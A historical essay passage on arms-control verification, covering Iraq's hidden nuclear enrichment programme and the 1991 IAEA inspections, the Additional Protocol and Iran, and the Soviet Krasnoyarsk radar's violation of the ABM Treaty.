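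Some of the cheating took place at a site that inspectors visited regularly. In 1988 a laboratory at Tuwaitha extracted 2.26 grams of plutonium from a spent fuel element that was exempt from safeguards. It later extracted another 2.7 grams from fuel that Iraq had made itself and irradiated in the Soviet-supplied reactor, in breach of its safeguards agreement. These amounts were tiny compared with the kilograms needed for a bomb, but inspectors checked that reactor twice a year and did not catch the second batch.

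The IAEA could have sought a special inspection of the rest of the site, but it had only press speculation to justify one. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later headed the IAEA, compared the agency to "a beat cop with a blindfold". Foreign intelligence services knew little more than the agency did. Pauly (2025) writes in *Sanctions with Inspectors* that Israel began to hear about the secret enrichment work only in 1989, and that the extent of the work surprised the United States after the war.

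### The move into hiding

Saddam Hussein gave Israel as his reason for wanting a bomb. In 1978, a year before he became president, he complained that Israel's nuclear monopoly in the region let it draw "red lines" for Arab states. Late in 1979 the director at Tuwaitha told Iraq's leading nuclear scientists that Saddam wanted a more "strategic" direction, which they took to mean weapons.

At first, Iraq bought what it needed openly. In 1976 it ordered a 40-megawatt research reactor, usually called Osirak, from France. The reactor would have operated under safeguards, but Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, shortly before it was due to start. Whether it could have supplied a weapons programme is still disputed. Iraqi scientists had estimated that it could make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice that, and Israeli estimates were about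 four times that.

Historians also disagree about what the raid achieved. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues from Iraqi sources that it set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it delayed an Iraqi bomb much. *Iraq Nuclear Overview*, by the American non-proliferation organisation NTI, puts the start of the weapons programme in the early 1970s. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a weapons programme, since Iraq had explored the option for years before it set up an organisation to pursue it. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran the enrichment work, told inspectors that the programme could not have gone ahead without the attack. He had an interest in blaming Israel, but the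 dates support him on the change of method, since Iraq formally decided late in 1981 to enrich its own uranium in secret.

Iraq spent more than $1 billion trying at least five ways to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of U-235.

| Method | How it works | Iraq's effort | State by January 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter U-235 curves more sharply | First choice from 1981, with plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat | At least a year late; first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium not expected before 1992 |
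| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium gas passes through barriers, the lighter isotope slightly faster | Second choice from 1981 | Largely abandoned in 1987 or 1988 |
| Gas centrifuges | Fast-spinning cylinders drive the heavier isotope outwards | Main work from the late 1980s, at Rashdiya | A few years from a plant making 10 kg a year |
| Chemical enrichment | The two isotopes behave slightly differently in chemical reactions | Meant to supply partly enriched uranium for the magnets | Close to a pilot plant |
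| Laser enrichment | A tuned laser excites only one isotope | A small effort from the 1970s | Set aside |

American engineers had used the electromagnetic method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and had later abandoned it. It was slow and expensive, but it appealed to Iraqi planners because much of the science was in published American documents, the main equipment was not on export control lists, and the machines had no fast-moving parts to master. In 1987 a Yugoslav firm contracted to build the first plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, with a target of 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Iraqis built a copy at Ash Sharqat on their own.

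Secrecy slowed the programme down. Saddam told his scientists to avoid foreign purchases that might alert intelligence agencies, and according to Pauly this ruled out both the plutonium route and large-scale centrifuge work. When Iraq considered an underground reactor, a foreign firm advised that other countries would probably detect it by national technical means, which helped to dissuade the Iraqis. Centrifuge work sped up only after 1988, when the programme came under Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. His ministry had contacts with German businessmen who supplied Iraq's arms industry, and they led the Iraqis to German centrifuge experts. This help made faster progress possible, but it also meant that more foreigners knew about the work.

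In 1988 Iraq formally decided to build nuclear weapons and aimed to have the first one by the summer of 1991. It planned to develop and make the weapon at a large complex at Al Atheer, which it later described to inspectors as a materials research centre.

### The crash plan of 1990

None of the enrichment plants was close to producing bomb material when Iraq invaded Kuwait. In mid-August 1990 the leadership therefore ordered its scientists to make a bomb within six months from the safeguarded reactor fuel. Unlike the earlier work, this plan meant removing material the IAEA had accounted for.

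The fuel contained 39.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, on average about 84 per cent U-235, in 175 fuel elements. One team was to dissolve the elements and recover the uranium, a second was to turn it into metal, and the centrifuge group at Rashdiya was to enrich the Soviet-supplied portion further. The first team planned to process one element a day, so all 175 would have taken almost six months. An inspector counting the fuel would have noticed the loss, but inspectors visited only twice a year, so Iraq might have finished much of the work before the next count.

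The plan fell behind almost at once. The centrifuge group needed about 50 machines, but only about 20 of its 50 carbon-fibre rotors were acceptable, and the embargo that followed the invasion kept out the parts and tools the group lacked. In December 1990 it expected to start feeding in uranium in July 1991 and to need another three to six months. The recovery plant at Tuwaitha was ready to begin work just before coalition bombing started on 17 January 1991 and destroyed it. By then, workers had cut the ends off one fuel element but had extracted no uranium.

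Iraq denies that it considered using the fuel before the invasion. Albright reports strong suspicions that Iraq's plans included this option from the beginning, but acknowledges that no document supports them.

### How near a bomb Iraq came

Estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. One is how soon Iraq could have built a single crude device from the reactor fuel. The post-war inspectors concluded that six months was impossible. Several thought Iraq could have finished by the end of 1991, or even by the middle of the year, if it had solved its remaining problems with the explosive lenses and the neutron source that starts the reaction. The IAEA judged that the plan might have yielded about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by the end of 1991, enough, in its words as quoted by NTI, for "a single low-yield nuclear device". Such a device would not have fitted a missile,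 because the design nearing completion was about 120 centimetres across and Iraq's Al Hussein missile could take only 70 to 80.

Albright projected that if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it would have had enough uranium for a first weapon by 1995 and for almost 20 by the end of the century. His projection assumes that Iraq would have had 2,500 working centrifuges by 1997, which is a large assumption because the programme could not equip a cascade of 50. Braut-Hegghammer describes "gross inefficiencies" in the programme but still places Iraq "on the threshold" of a weapons capability by 1991. Pauly reports that Braut-Hegghammer and another historian, Gudrun Harrer, both think Iraq would probably have acquired nuclear weapons during the 1990s if it had stayed out of Kuwait.

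The range of estimates has never narrowed much. A briefing in the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) gave estimates from months to three or four years, and explained that inspectors lacked documents and got inconsistent answers from the Iraqis. According to all the estimates, the war stopped the programme, not the inspectors, and the coalition's pilots knew little about what they were stopping.

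### The 1991 inspections

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to declare all its nuclear weapons material and the plants for making it, and the IAEA had to inspect at once. A parallel UN commission, UNSCOM, dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

Iraq's senior weapons scientists advised Kamel to admit everything, because they could not hide programmes with thousands of employees from inspectors who could go anywhere. According to a lecture based on Iraqi records and private archives (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023), Kamel considered everything from full cooperation to none, and chose to declare only what outsiders already knew. Iraqi intelligence officers complained in memos that they could not keep up such a story for months.

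In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any material usable in weapons. In its second, on 27 April, it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a plant that produced uranium concentrate. It left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer, Rashdiya and several other sites, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of IAEA reports.

A team of 35 inspectors arrived in mid-May and soon located most of the safeguarded fuel. The Iraqis had moved some of it to pits on farmland at the height of the bombing, without anyone spotting it from the air. In the rest of Tuwaitha the team found wrecked buildings without equipment, burned records, and rubble brought in to cover traces of earlier work. The Iraqis claimed to have been making transformers at Tarmiya, but the site had a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. In Vienna, a veteran of the wartime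 American bomb project examined the team's photographs of the site and recognised the layout from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where he had seen it in the 1940s. He said one hall was for enriching uranium to about 5 per cent and the smaller one for enriching it further.

Meanwhile, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large buried discs, which were the magnets, near Tuwaitha just after the team had left. A second team, under David Kay, followed the discs to a military camp, where guards refused it entry for three days. By the time the team got in, the discs had gone. It then arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards argued at the front gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Others drove after it and photographed the equipment on the trucks despite warning shots. Braut-Hegghammer puts the number of trucks at 85, and Thorne puts it at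 nearly a hundred.

Faced with the photographs and a threat of further action, Iraq handed over a third declaration on 7 July. It admitted to three methods of enrichment and to the unreported uranium, but still maintained that it had complied with the NPT and denied that it had worked on weapons. In September, acting on intelligence, a team entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found the programme's files. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back for about six hours and removed those on weapon design, then held the inspectors in a car park for four days. The inspectors kept a progress report that described work on an implosion bomb. On 21 October Iraq admitted that Al Atheer was for nuclear weapons work.

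About nine and a half years passed between Iraq's decision to enrich uranium in secret, late in 1981, and the convoy photographs of June 1991 that exposed the programme. The crash plan stayed hidden for five years. In November 1991, according to an IAEA report, the eighth inspection team thought that the work in Iraq could gradually shift from searching to monitoring. Nobody outside Iraq yet knew about the crash plan, or that Rashdiya was the main centrifuge site. Defectors had named Rashdiya in 1991, but inspectors gave it only a cursory visit and Iraq denied its importance. Both facts came out after Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then handed over more than half a million pages of documents, 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fibre for more than a thousand centrifuges.

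### Access that Iraq had not agreed to in the treaty

These inspections found most of a large programme within six months, and both sceptics and optimists about verification can cite them. They are weak evidence of what treaty inspectors could have done, because no state had ever accepted in a treaty the terms imposed on Iraq. Inspectors could go anywhere and seize papers. Iraq could not refuse without risking a renewed war, and comprehensive sanctions stayed in place on a country that had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals. Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador to the UN, said the resolution treated Iraq as a defeated state with no sovereign right to resist.

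Governments also gave the inspectors satellite pictures and defectors' reports, which the IAEA had never received for its ordinary visits. According to *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, 34 teams had carried out 573 site inspections and spent 5,057 working days in the country by July 1997, not counting routine monitoring. Even so, Iraq hid the crash plan until Kamel left.

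The episode better supports a narrower point, that governments' own intelligence and the inspectors' access were each weak alone. Satellites had passed over Tarmiya for years without anyone identifying it, and inspectors who were inside it in May did not know what it was. Someone who knew the technology then identified it from photographs taken inside.

### Why Iraq could not prove it had stopped

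Under Resolution 687, the Security Council would consider lifting sanctions once Iraq had disarmed completely and verifiably. Iraq largely did disarm. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons, and it abandoned the nuclear programme. But it had destroyed the weapons to make its false declarations true, so it had no witnesses and few records to show when inspectors asked where they had gone. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told American interrogators that destroying them without UN supervision had been a mistake.

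This left Iraq in what Braut-Hegghammer (2020) calls the "cheater's dilemma". Each new admission proved that earlier declarations had been lies and made it less likely that sanctions would be lifted, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The resolution made this worse because it did not automatically lift sanctions if Iraq complied. That decision was left to the Security Council, and several of its members had just fought Iraq.

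Her second finding is that Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Kamel's defection, when Saddam ordered full cooperation. Ministers spent hours pleading with subordinates to believe that the order was genuine. Some people hid centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or offer them to the next regime. Senior officials did not believe Saddam when he told them that Iraq had no weapons left. The government had rewarded concealment for years and could not easily end it by decree, and every document found in a garden looked to inspectors like concealment by the state.

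Pauly thinks this account puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In his view the main obstacle was that the United States could not convince Saddam that sanctions would end if he complied, and after 1998 Washington openly said they would last as long as he ruled. He cites a recorded August 1991 meeting at which Saddam complained, "I have given them everything," and said he had not received even a piece of bread in exchange. The recording shows that Saddam expected nothing from cooperation, but it is poor evidence that he had tried it, since Iraq was then still denying its weapon design work and would hide the crash plan for another four years.

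Joint inspection teams had made more than 40 visits since 1996 to Iraqi sites capable of banned work when the IAEA (1997) reported no sign of prohibited equipment, materials or activities. A year later the agency called its picture of the old programme "technically coherent", but warned that finding no indication of banned items did not establish that none existed. It thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and some components. No inspectorate could honestly have given more assurance, but governments that already distrusted Iraq took this caution as doubt.

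In October 1998 Saddam ended cooperation with the inspectors, who left in December. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq that month, and weapons inspections did not resume for four years. Albright, revising his history in October 2002, wrote that the inspectors' absence raised "deep concern that Iraq is making steady progress toward nuclear weapons", although he knew of no evidence that Iraq had obtained the material for one. He reasoned, as careful outsiders typically did, that Iraq had hidden things before, had kept its scientific teams together, and could now work unobserved.

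Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began on 20 March. Afterwards the CIA's Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of a coordinated effort to restart the programme after 1991, though it concluded that Saddam had meant to revive his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. An official American inquiry concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "almost completely wrong" about Iraq's nuclear work.

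It is debatable how much Iraq's failure to prove it had disarmed contributed to the 2003 war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into those who think Washington mainly feared Iraqi weapons and their possible transfer to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to extend American dominance. If the second group is right, a full accounting of Iraq's weapons might have made little difference. But the public case for the war rested on fear of those weapons, and Iraq's record of deceit made that fear credible abroad. Braut-Hegghammer notes that governments across Europe and the Middle East also believed Iraq had such weapons. NTI, citing the Survey Group, gives another explanation, that Saddam exaggerated his capabilities to deter his enemies, but Pauly found no new support for this in the Iraqi records.

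### The Additional Protocol

After six years of negotiation, the IAEA's members approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997. It addresses nearly all the weaknesses in inspections that Iraq had exploited. A state that adopts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit any building on a declared nuclear site at short notice, so a state could no longer keep them out of three-quarters of a site, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha. They can also seek access to other locations to settle a question, and take swabs there. Swabs are useful because uranium dust is very hard to remove completely, and laboratories can measure the enrichment of single particles.

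The protocol also lets an honest state obtain a finding that its declarations are complete as well as correct, which Iraq had no way to do before. Iraq's new government applied the protocol provisionally, which led the Security Council to lift the old nuclear restrictions in December 2010. Iraq ratified the protocol in 2012, by which time it was in force in 119 states.

The protocol prompted at least one confession. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers four years earlier. The experiment was small, and the state had little wish to hide it. Joining the protocol is voluntary, however, and the harder cases tend to stay out. Syria never adopted it, and in 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor.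 Egypt had not signed by 2012 either, citing Israel's position outside the NPT. Refusing to join may raise suspicion, as Goldschmidt and Dalton say of Iran and Syria, but it doesn't help inspectors work out where to look.

### Iran as a test

Iran was a harder test of the new methods, and the results were mixed. It had not adopted the protocol when an exile opposition group revealed in August 2002 that it was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. In August 2003 inspectors took swabs at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, where Iran had worked on centrifuges. The IAEA reported that autumn that the swabs contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match the material Iran had declared. These particles were the agency's first strong physical evidence in Iran, whereas inspectors in Iraq in 1991 had to chase vehicles to get proof of enrichment. But the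 agency would not have known to look without the exiles.

Iran then signed the protocol in December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it. It stopped in February 2006, when the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. It applied the protocol again from January 2016, under its nuclear deal with six powers, and stopped again in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and reimposed sanctions. Both times, the political bargain behind the wider access broke down, and inspectors lost their best tools just as other governments were growing more suspicious.

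While the rules applied, inspectors used protocol access to visit several undeclared places in 2019 and 2020, after Israel had stolen an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. Swabs from some of these places contained uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. The IAEA tied most of this to a weapons-related programme that had ended in the early 2000s. Inspectors could therefore find evidence of cheating after 15 years or more, which is impressive forensic work but a very long delay for a party relying on the treaty.

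Iran made the uranium that most alarmed other governments in 2025 in declared plants that inspectors visited. The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapon grade. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because of undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and the agency could no longer verify where the stockpile was.

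The 1991 war gave inspectors unlimited access in Iraq, but they lost much of their access in Iran after it was bombed, because the attackers did not occupy the country or impose ceasefire terms like those imposed on Iraq. Before the bombing, the IAEA could give the size of Iran's stockpile to within a kilogram. Afterwards, as in Iraq after 1998, it had to judge a state that had the necessary knowledge and a history of concealment, without inspectors at its most important sites.

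## The Krasnoyarsk radar: evidence from satellites and both governments' records

The Soviet biological programme and Iraq's enrichment plants stayed secret for years because outsiders did not know what was happening inside the buildings. The Soviet Union could not hide the radar station it began building in central Siberia around 1981 in the same way. One of the station's two antenna buildings was to stand 86 metres high, and American satellites could photograph it whenever the sky was clear. So Moscow lied about the station's purpose. It said the radar would track objects in space, which the ABM Treaty allowed anywhere, but the radar's main purpose was to warn of missile attack, which the treaty allowed only from the country's edge. The station stood at Abalakovo, a small town near Yeniseysk and north of the city of Krasnoyarsk, and documents refer to it by all three names.

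### Why the rule kept radars at the edge

An early-warning radar on the country's edge, facing outward as the treaty required, detects incoming warheads but loses them once they pass over it. An inland radar that looks across its own country could follow them for longer and send their tracks to the smaller radars that steer interceptors, which engineers call battle management.

The rule also gave each side time to react, because large radars took a long time to build. In September 1988 the American Secretary of State, George Shultz, told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that the other side "could see them coming", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. If a country already had a large inland radar, its rival would lose some of that warning.

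### What the satellites showed

American analysts identified the station in July 1983, when it was about half built. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report that the government released in 2011, estimated that work had been under way for two to two and a half years, based on similar Soviet radars whose construction analysts had followed from the start. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, reconnaissance satellites could pick out objects about ten centimetres across, but cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed the discovery.

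The radar therefore went undetected for less than three years, compared with about nine and a half for Iraq's enrichment work and more than fourteen for the Soviet biological programme. American officials did not expect it to be working before 1987, so they had about four years to object.

The analysts also concluded from the photographs that the new station was for early warning. It lay about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, and its antennas faced north-east across eastern Siberia, where Soviet early-warning coverage had a gap. The antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of the early-warning radars at Pechora, in the Arctic, and at Lyaki. Soviet satellite-tracking radars, by contrast, combined faces at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to cover the whole sky, and the battle-management radars near Moscow leaned at 25 degrees.

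The Soviet explanation had some basis. Since 1972 Soviet planners had intended their early-warning radars to also help track satellites, and Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, is sure that this one would have done so. But it was the same type as the Pechora radar, which everyone agreed was for early warning, and he concludes that it should have counted as an early-warning radar too. Some American scientists were less certain at first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) treated the case as a dispute about how to interpret Soviet intentions. The Soviet records that later settled the question were still secret.

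### How the Soviet government chose the site

Podvig traces the station to a plan the Soviet government approved in September 1979 for a series of new radars, including one near Yeniseysk to watch the north-east. A radar covering that direction could lawfully be built only on or near the Arctic coast, and planners considered Norilsk.

Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) discusses a 1995 book in which two Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, describe how the site was chosen. Norilsk had brutal weather and nothing to support a large building project. After long internal debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff tipped the decision towards the inland site. The two experts call the economic argument "the determining factor" and add that nobody imagined the political trouble that would follow. A later and less authoritative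 account, Mind.ua's *Stopping Missiles in the Air*, says that the difficulty of building at Pechora had put the General Staff off building in the Arctic.

The CIA had worked out much of this by itself. The subtitle of its report *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) describes the station as closing the final gap in early-warning coverage. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), the analysts concluded in June 1986 that the Soviets had built inland to be near transport and save money. The CIA's account and the Soviet experts' account agree, which is good evidence because neither depended on the other. The CIA wrote its report nine years before the Soviet experts published their book in 1995, and the report remained secret until 2000.

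However, the Soviet experts were recalling the decision long afterwards, and no planning paper from 1979 has confirmed their account of the debate. The planners clearly knew of a lawful alternative, but it is less clear how seriously they discussed the treaty or whether anyone warned them that the Americans would see through the space-tracking story.

### Katayev's note

In 1984 President Reagan formally charged the Soviet Union with violating the treaty, and he repeated the charge in a report to Congress the next year. In November 1986 Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, mentioned the radar in a speech about Soviet missile defences. Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official whose papers also document the biological weapons cover-up, went through the speech point by point for his superiors.

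On 24 December he wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts the Article 6B of the ABM Treaty" because its antenna faced the interior, according to a translation published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. He also wrote that Soviet officials had given the Americans "numerous explanations" about space, which the Americans disputed.

Katayev had no reason to exaggerate the breach in a private memorandum to a department that dealt with the arms industry. His note shows that the party's specialists knew by the end of 1986 that the American charge was right, yet Soviet diplomats kept denying the breach for almost three more years.

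### The radars in Greenland and England

Moscow meanwhile accused the United States of the same offence. The United States was replacing old dish-type early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large phased arrays. Both sites were outside American territory rather than on its edge.

The United States replied that both stations had existed when the treaty was signed and that the treaty allowed each side to modernise what it had. Viktor Karpov, the Soviet negotiator, answered that none of the five radars at the two sites in 1972 was a phased array, and that the new ones far exceeded the treaty's power limit. He said the United States could have built them lawfully in Connecticut, but not in Greenland. Shevardnadze agreed that modernisation was legal but denied that the new radars qualified, and asked to send Soviet experts to Thule. Shultz saw no use in a visit,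 because nobody disputed what was there.

The Soviet complaint raised a real legal question, which the treaty's joint commission could not settle. But the United States said openly that its radars were for early warning and argued that the treaty permitted them. The Soviet Union hid the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, which suggests that its officials doubted they could defend it legally.

Soviet leaders also used the complaint to bargain. In November 1987 six senior officials, including Shevardnadze and the head of the KGB, signed a paper on how to handle the dispute. The National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* shows that one idea was to mothball all three radars and drop all the charges. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The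 signatories then wrote that all the "other" American accusations were false, but did not say this about Krasnoyarsk.

### A tour, a freeze and a stalled review

By then Americans had been inside the station. In September 1987 Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, took three members of Congress, along with scientists and journalists, to see it. The visitors found empty buildings and shoddy work, and nobody stopped them from taking more than a thousand photographs. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour might be a way for the Soviets to admit a mistake without saying so.

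On 23 October Gorbachev told Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the radar had to be dismantled. A freeze would have left the Soviet Union with a half-built radar that it could finish later, and the rule was meant to prevent that kind of head start.

The treaty required a review every five years, and the next was due by October 1988. American officials disagreed about whether to use the review to declare a "material breach", the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. By declaring one, the United States would have claimed the right under international law to suspend some or all of the treaty. In July the national security adviser, Colin Powell, sent Reagan a staff paper with the arguments (*Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*).

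Supporters of declaring the radar a material breach thought that if the government refused, later governments would never act on less obvious breaches. Opponents pointed out that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. They argued that if Washington made the gravest charge available and then did nothing, it would look weak and undermine its later complaints. Three of the five advisers at the meeting, including the defence secretary and the director of the CIA, favoured the declaration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988).

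Later that month Karpov offered to scrap the station while still insisting it was for tracking objects in space. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* linked the offer to the advisers' vote. But at the review in Geneva, from 24 to 31 August, the Soviet delegation still attached conditions. Afterwards the U.S. government said it would have to consider declaring a material breach and could not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood.

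The United States also complained about some smaller radars that Soviet forces had moved from a test range to Gomel, in Belarus. Shevardnadze dismissed one of them as a van. Powell told him that the equipment's purpose did not matter because the treaty restricted where it could be. That rule had also made it easy for the Americans to establish the facts when they visited Gomel.

### The research-centre offer

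Gorbachev next proposed turning Krasnoyarsk into an international centre for space research. Shevardnadze pressed the idea on Shultz in September 1988, asking why anyone would destroy a costly building that scientists from many countries could use. He said experts could inspect the equipment and remove any that violated the treaty.

Shultz wanted to know whether the radar itself would survive. If it did, the Soviets could convert it back, even if foreign scientists worked there in the meantime. Karpov suggested replacing the transmitting antenna with a dish, which could not have given early warning of missiles in the same way.

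In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, the American arms control advisers Nitze and Timbie then set two tests for any settlement. The site had to have no early-warning capability, and whatever remained could not let the Soviet Union build a forbidden radar there faster than the negotiators of 1972 had expected. Nitze and Timbie concluded that the Soviets would have to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them, but might keep the power supply and some support buildings. This was a practical way to deal with equipment that had more than one use, because the Americans could check from above whether the two large buildings were gone and did not have to judge what the Soviets intended.

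The two governments did not settle the matter before Reagan left office. Two days before his term ended, he wrote in his diary that there was no time to change the charge to a material breach, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

### Shevardnadze's admission

In September 1989 Gorbachev promised President George Bush in a letter that he would take the station down without conditions. Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker the same in Wyoming. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid, directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* reports that he called for openness about such decisions and complained of the money wasted on building the station and the cost of demolishing it.

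Shevardnadze also said that the leadership had needed time to learn "the whole truth" about the radar, and implied that the military had misled the civilians. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 paper two years earlier. The signature shows that he knew by then how weak the Soviet case was, but it doesn't show what the military had told him when he became foreign minister in 1985.

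Demolition began slowly. In late May 1990 an American source said that signs of demolition had appeared only in the previous few days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*. Almost seven years had passed since the satellites found the station, so getting the Soviet government to act had taken more than twice as long as detecting the station.

### Bad faith or convenience

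The Soviet leadership may never have meant to keep the treaty. The defence minister, who was also a member of the Politburo, made the decision. The planners had a lawful site available, and their government defended the unlawful one by giving a false account of its purpose. An American official quoted by the Los Angeles Times in the mid-1980s thought that the treaty must simply have had a low priority in Moscow, since the Soviets could have obeyed it by spending somewhat more.

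The evidence is stronger for the other reading, that the planners broke one rule because obeying it was expensive, and that they expected little trouble and did not intend to abandon the treaty. The CIA and the Soviet insiders agree about the motive, and the leaders eventually demolished the station to save the treaty, as Shevardnadze told parliament.

Even if Soviet leaders broke the rule only to save money, as the second reading holds, they acted in bad faith by lying about the breach for six years. But the second reading does change the lesson for anyone designing an agreement. The saving on one construction project was enough to tempt a superpower into a violation that satellites were almost bound to find, apparently because its planners did not think being found out would do them much harm.

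A third suggestion is that the station was a hedge against American missile defences. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* used the word "hedge" in its headline, while judging the station ideal for filling the gap in warning coverage. Soviet leaders did try to use the radar as a bargaining chip after its discovery, but the 1979 decision came before Reagan began his missile-defence programme in 1983, and nothing in the known records suggests that the planners built it to trade away.

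American pressure helped to reverse the breach, but it had little effect for the first four years. It worked once Gorbachev was in power and wanted a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, which he could not get while the radar stood.

### How much the radar was worth

The Soviet Union gained almost no military advantage from the station, which never operated. Podvig doubts that even the finished radar would have mattered much. The only American missiles that could have exploited the gap in radar coverage it was meant to close were the C-4s on submarines in the Pacific. Those missiles were unlikely weapons for a surprise first strike because they could not destroy protected military targets.

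In 1988 twenty US senators, including Bob Dole and John McCain, wrote to Reagan that the radar was probably meant for battle management rather than early warning. They argued that it would have about ten times the power of each radar in an American missile-defence system planned in 1969, and that an early-warning station would not have been built so far inland, where it would give at least six minutes less warning. But the cost of building in the Arctic is enough to explain the choice of site without a secret defence plan. Podvig's history makes this explanation easier to believe, since Soviet planners repeatedly accepted gaps in coverage and needed only to be able to detect a massive attack.

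The radar could not have defended the country alone. It needed to pass its data to other radars and to interceptors that the Soviet Union had not deployed beyond Moscow. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that Gates told Congress such stations were fixed, "potentially quite vulnerable" to attack, and liable to be blinded by nuclear explosions. The main loss to the United States was time. Most American officials thought the half-finished buildings had already shortened the warning they would get of a nationwide defence.

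### The charge in the argument over missile defence

The ABM Treaty stood in the way of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars. The programme aimed to develop defences, some of them based in space, against nuclear missiles. The Soviet radar was useful to people who thought the treaty was a bad deal. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, said that radars of this kind were the foundation of any defence of a whole territory. *Soviet SALT Cheating*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited the radar as a sign that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war.

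The government's own analysts were more cautious. Its photographic interpreters judged in January 1984 that the station was for early warning, and in 1986 the CIA attributed its inland location to cost. Both reports were secret, so the public could not compare them with the Pentagon's claims. Some doubts did become public in June 1985, when a CIA officer told a congressional hearing that the radar could feed data to a missile defence, but that this did not mean the Soviets intended to build one. Gates acknowledged that analysts disagreed about how well the radar would suit missile defence.

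The public accusation was partly right. The Soviet Union had broken the treaty even if, as the CIA thought, the station was an early-warning radar, because the treaty prohibited such a radar at that location. But when the US government said in August 1988 that Soviet conduct as a whole suggested preparations for a nationwide defence, it portrayed the station as more threatening than its analysts had judged it to be from the evidence.

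The charge was also awkward for supporters of missile defence. Reagan's administration favoured a "broad interpretation" of the treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based weapons. According to the 1988 staff paper, opponents of declaring a material breach feared that it would make Washington appear to be abandoning the treaty and lead Congress to require compliance by law, which could restrict Reagan's programme. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supported the treaty, thought Moscow would be foolish to demolish the station to save the treaty while the administration kept to its broad interpretation, but Gorbachev had it demolished.

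### The end of the treaty

The ABM Treaty lasted another twelve years after demolition began. In 2002 the United States, which had spent years demanding Soviet compliance, lawfully withdrew to develop its own missile defences rather than secretly violating the treaty. It gave six months' notice, so Russia knew in advance when the limits would lapse.

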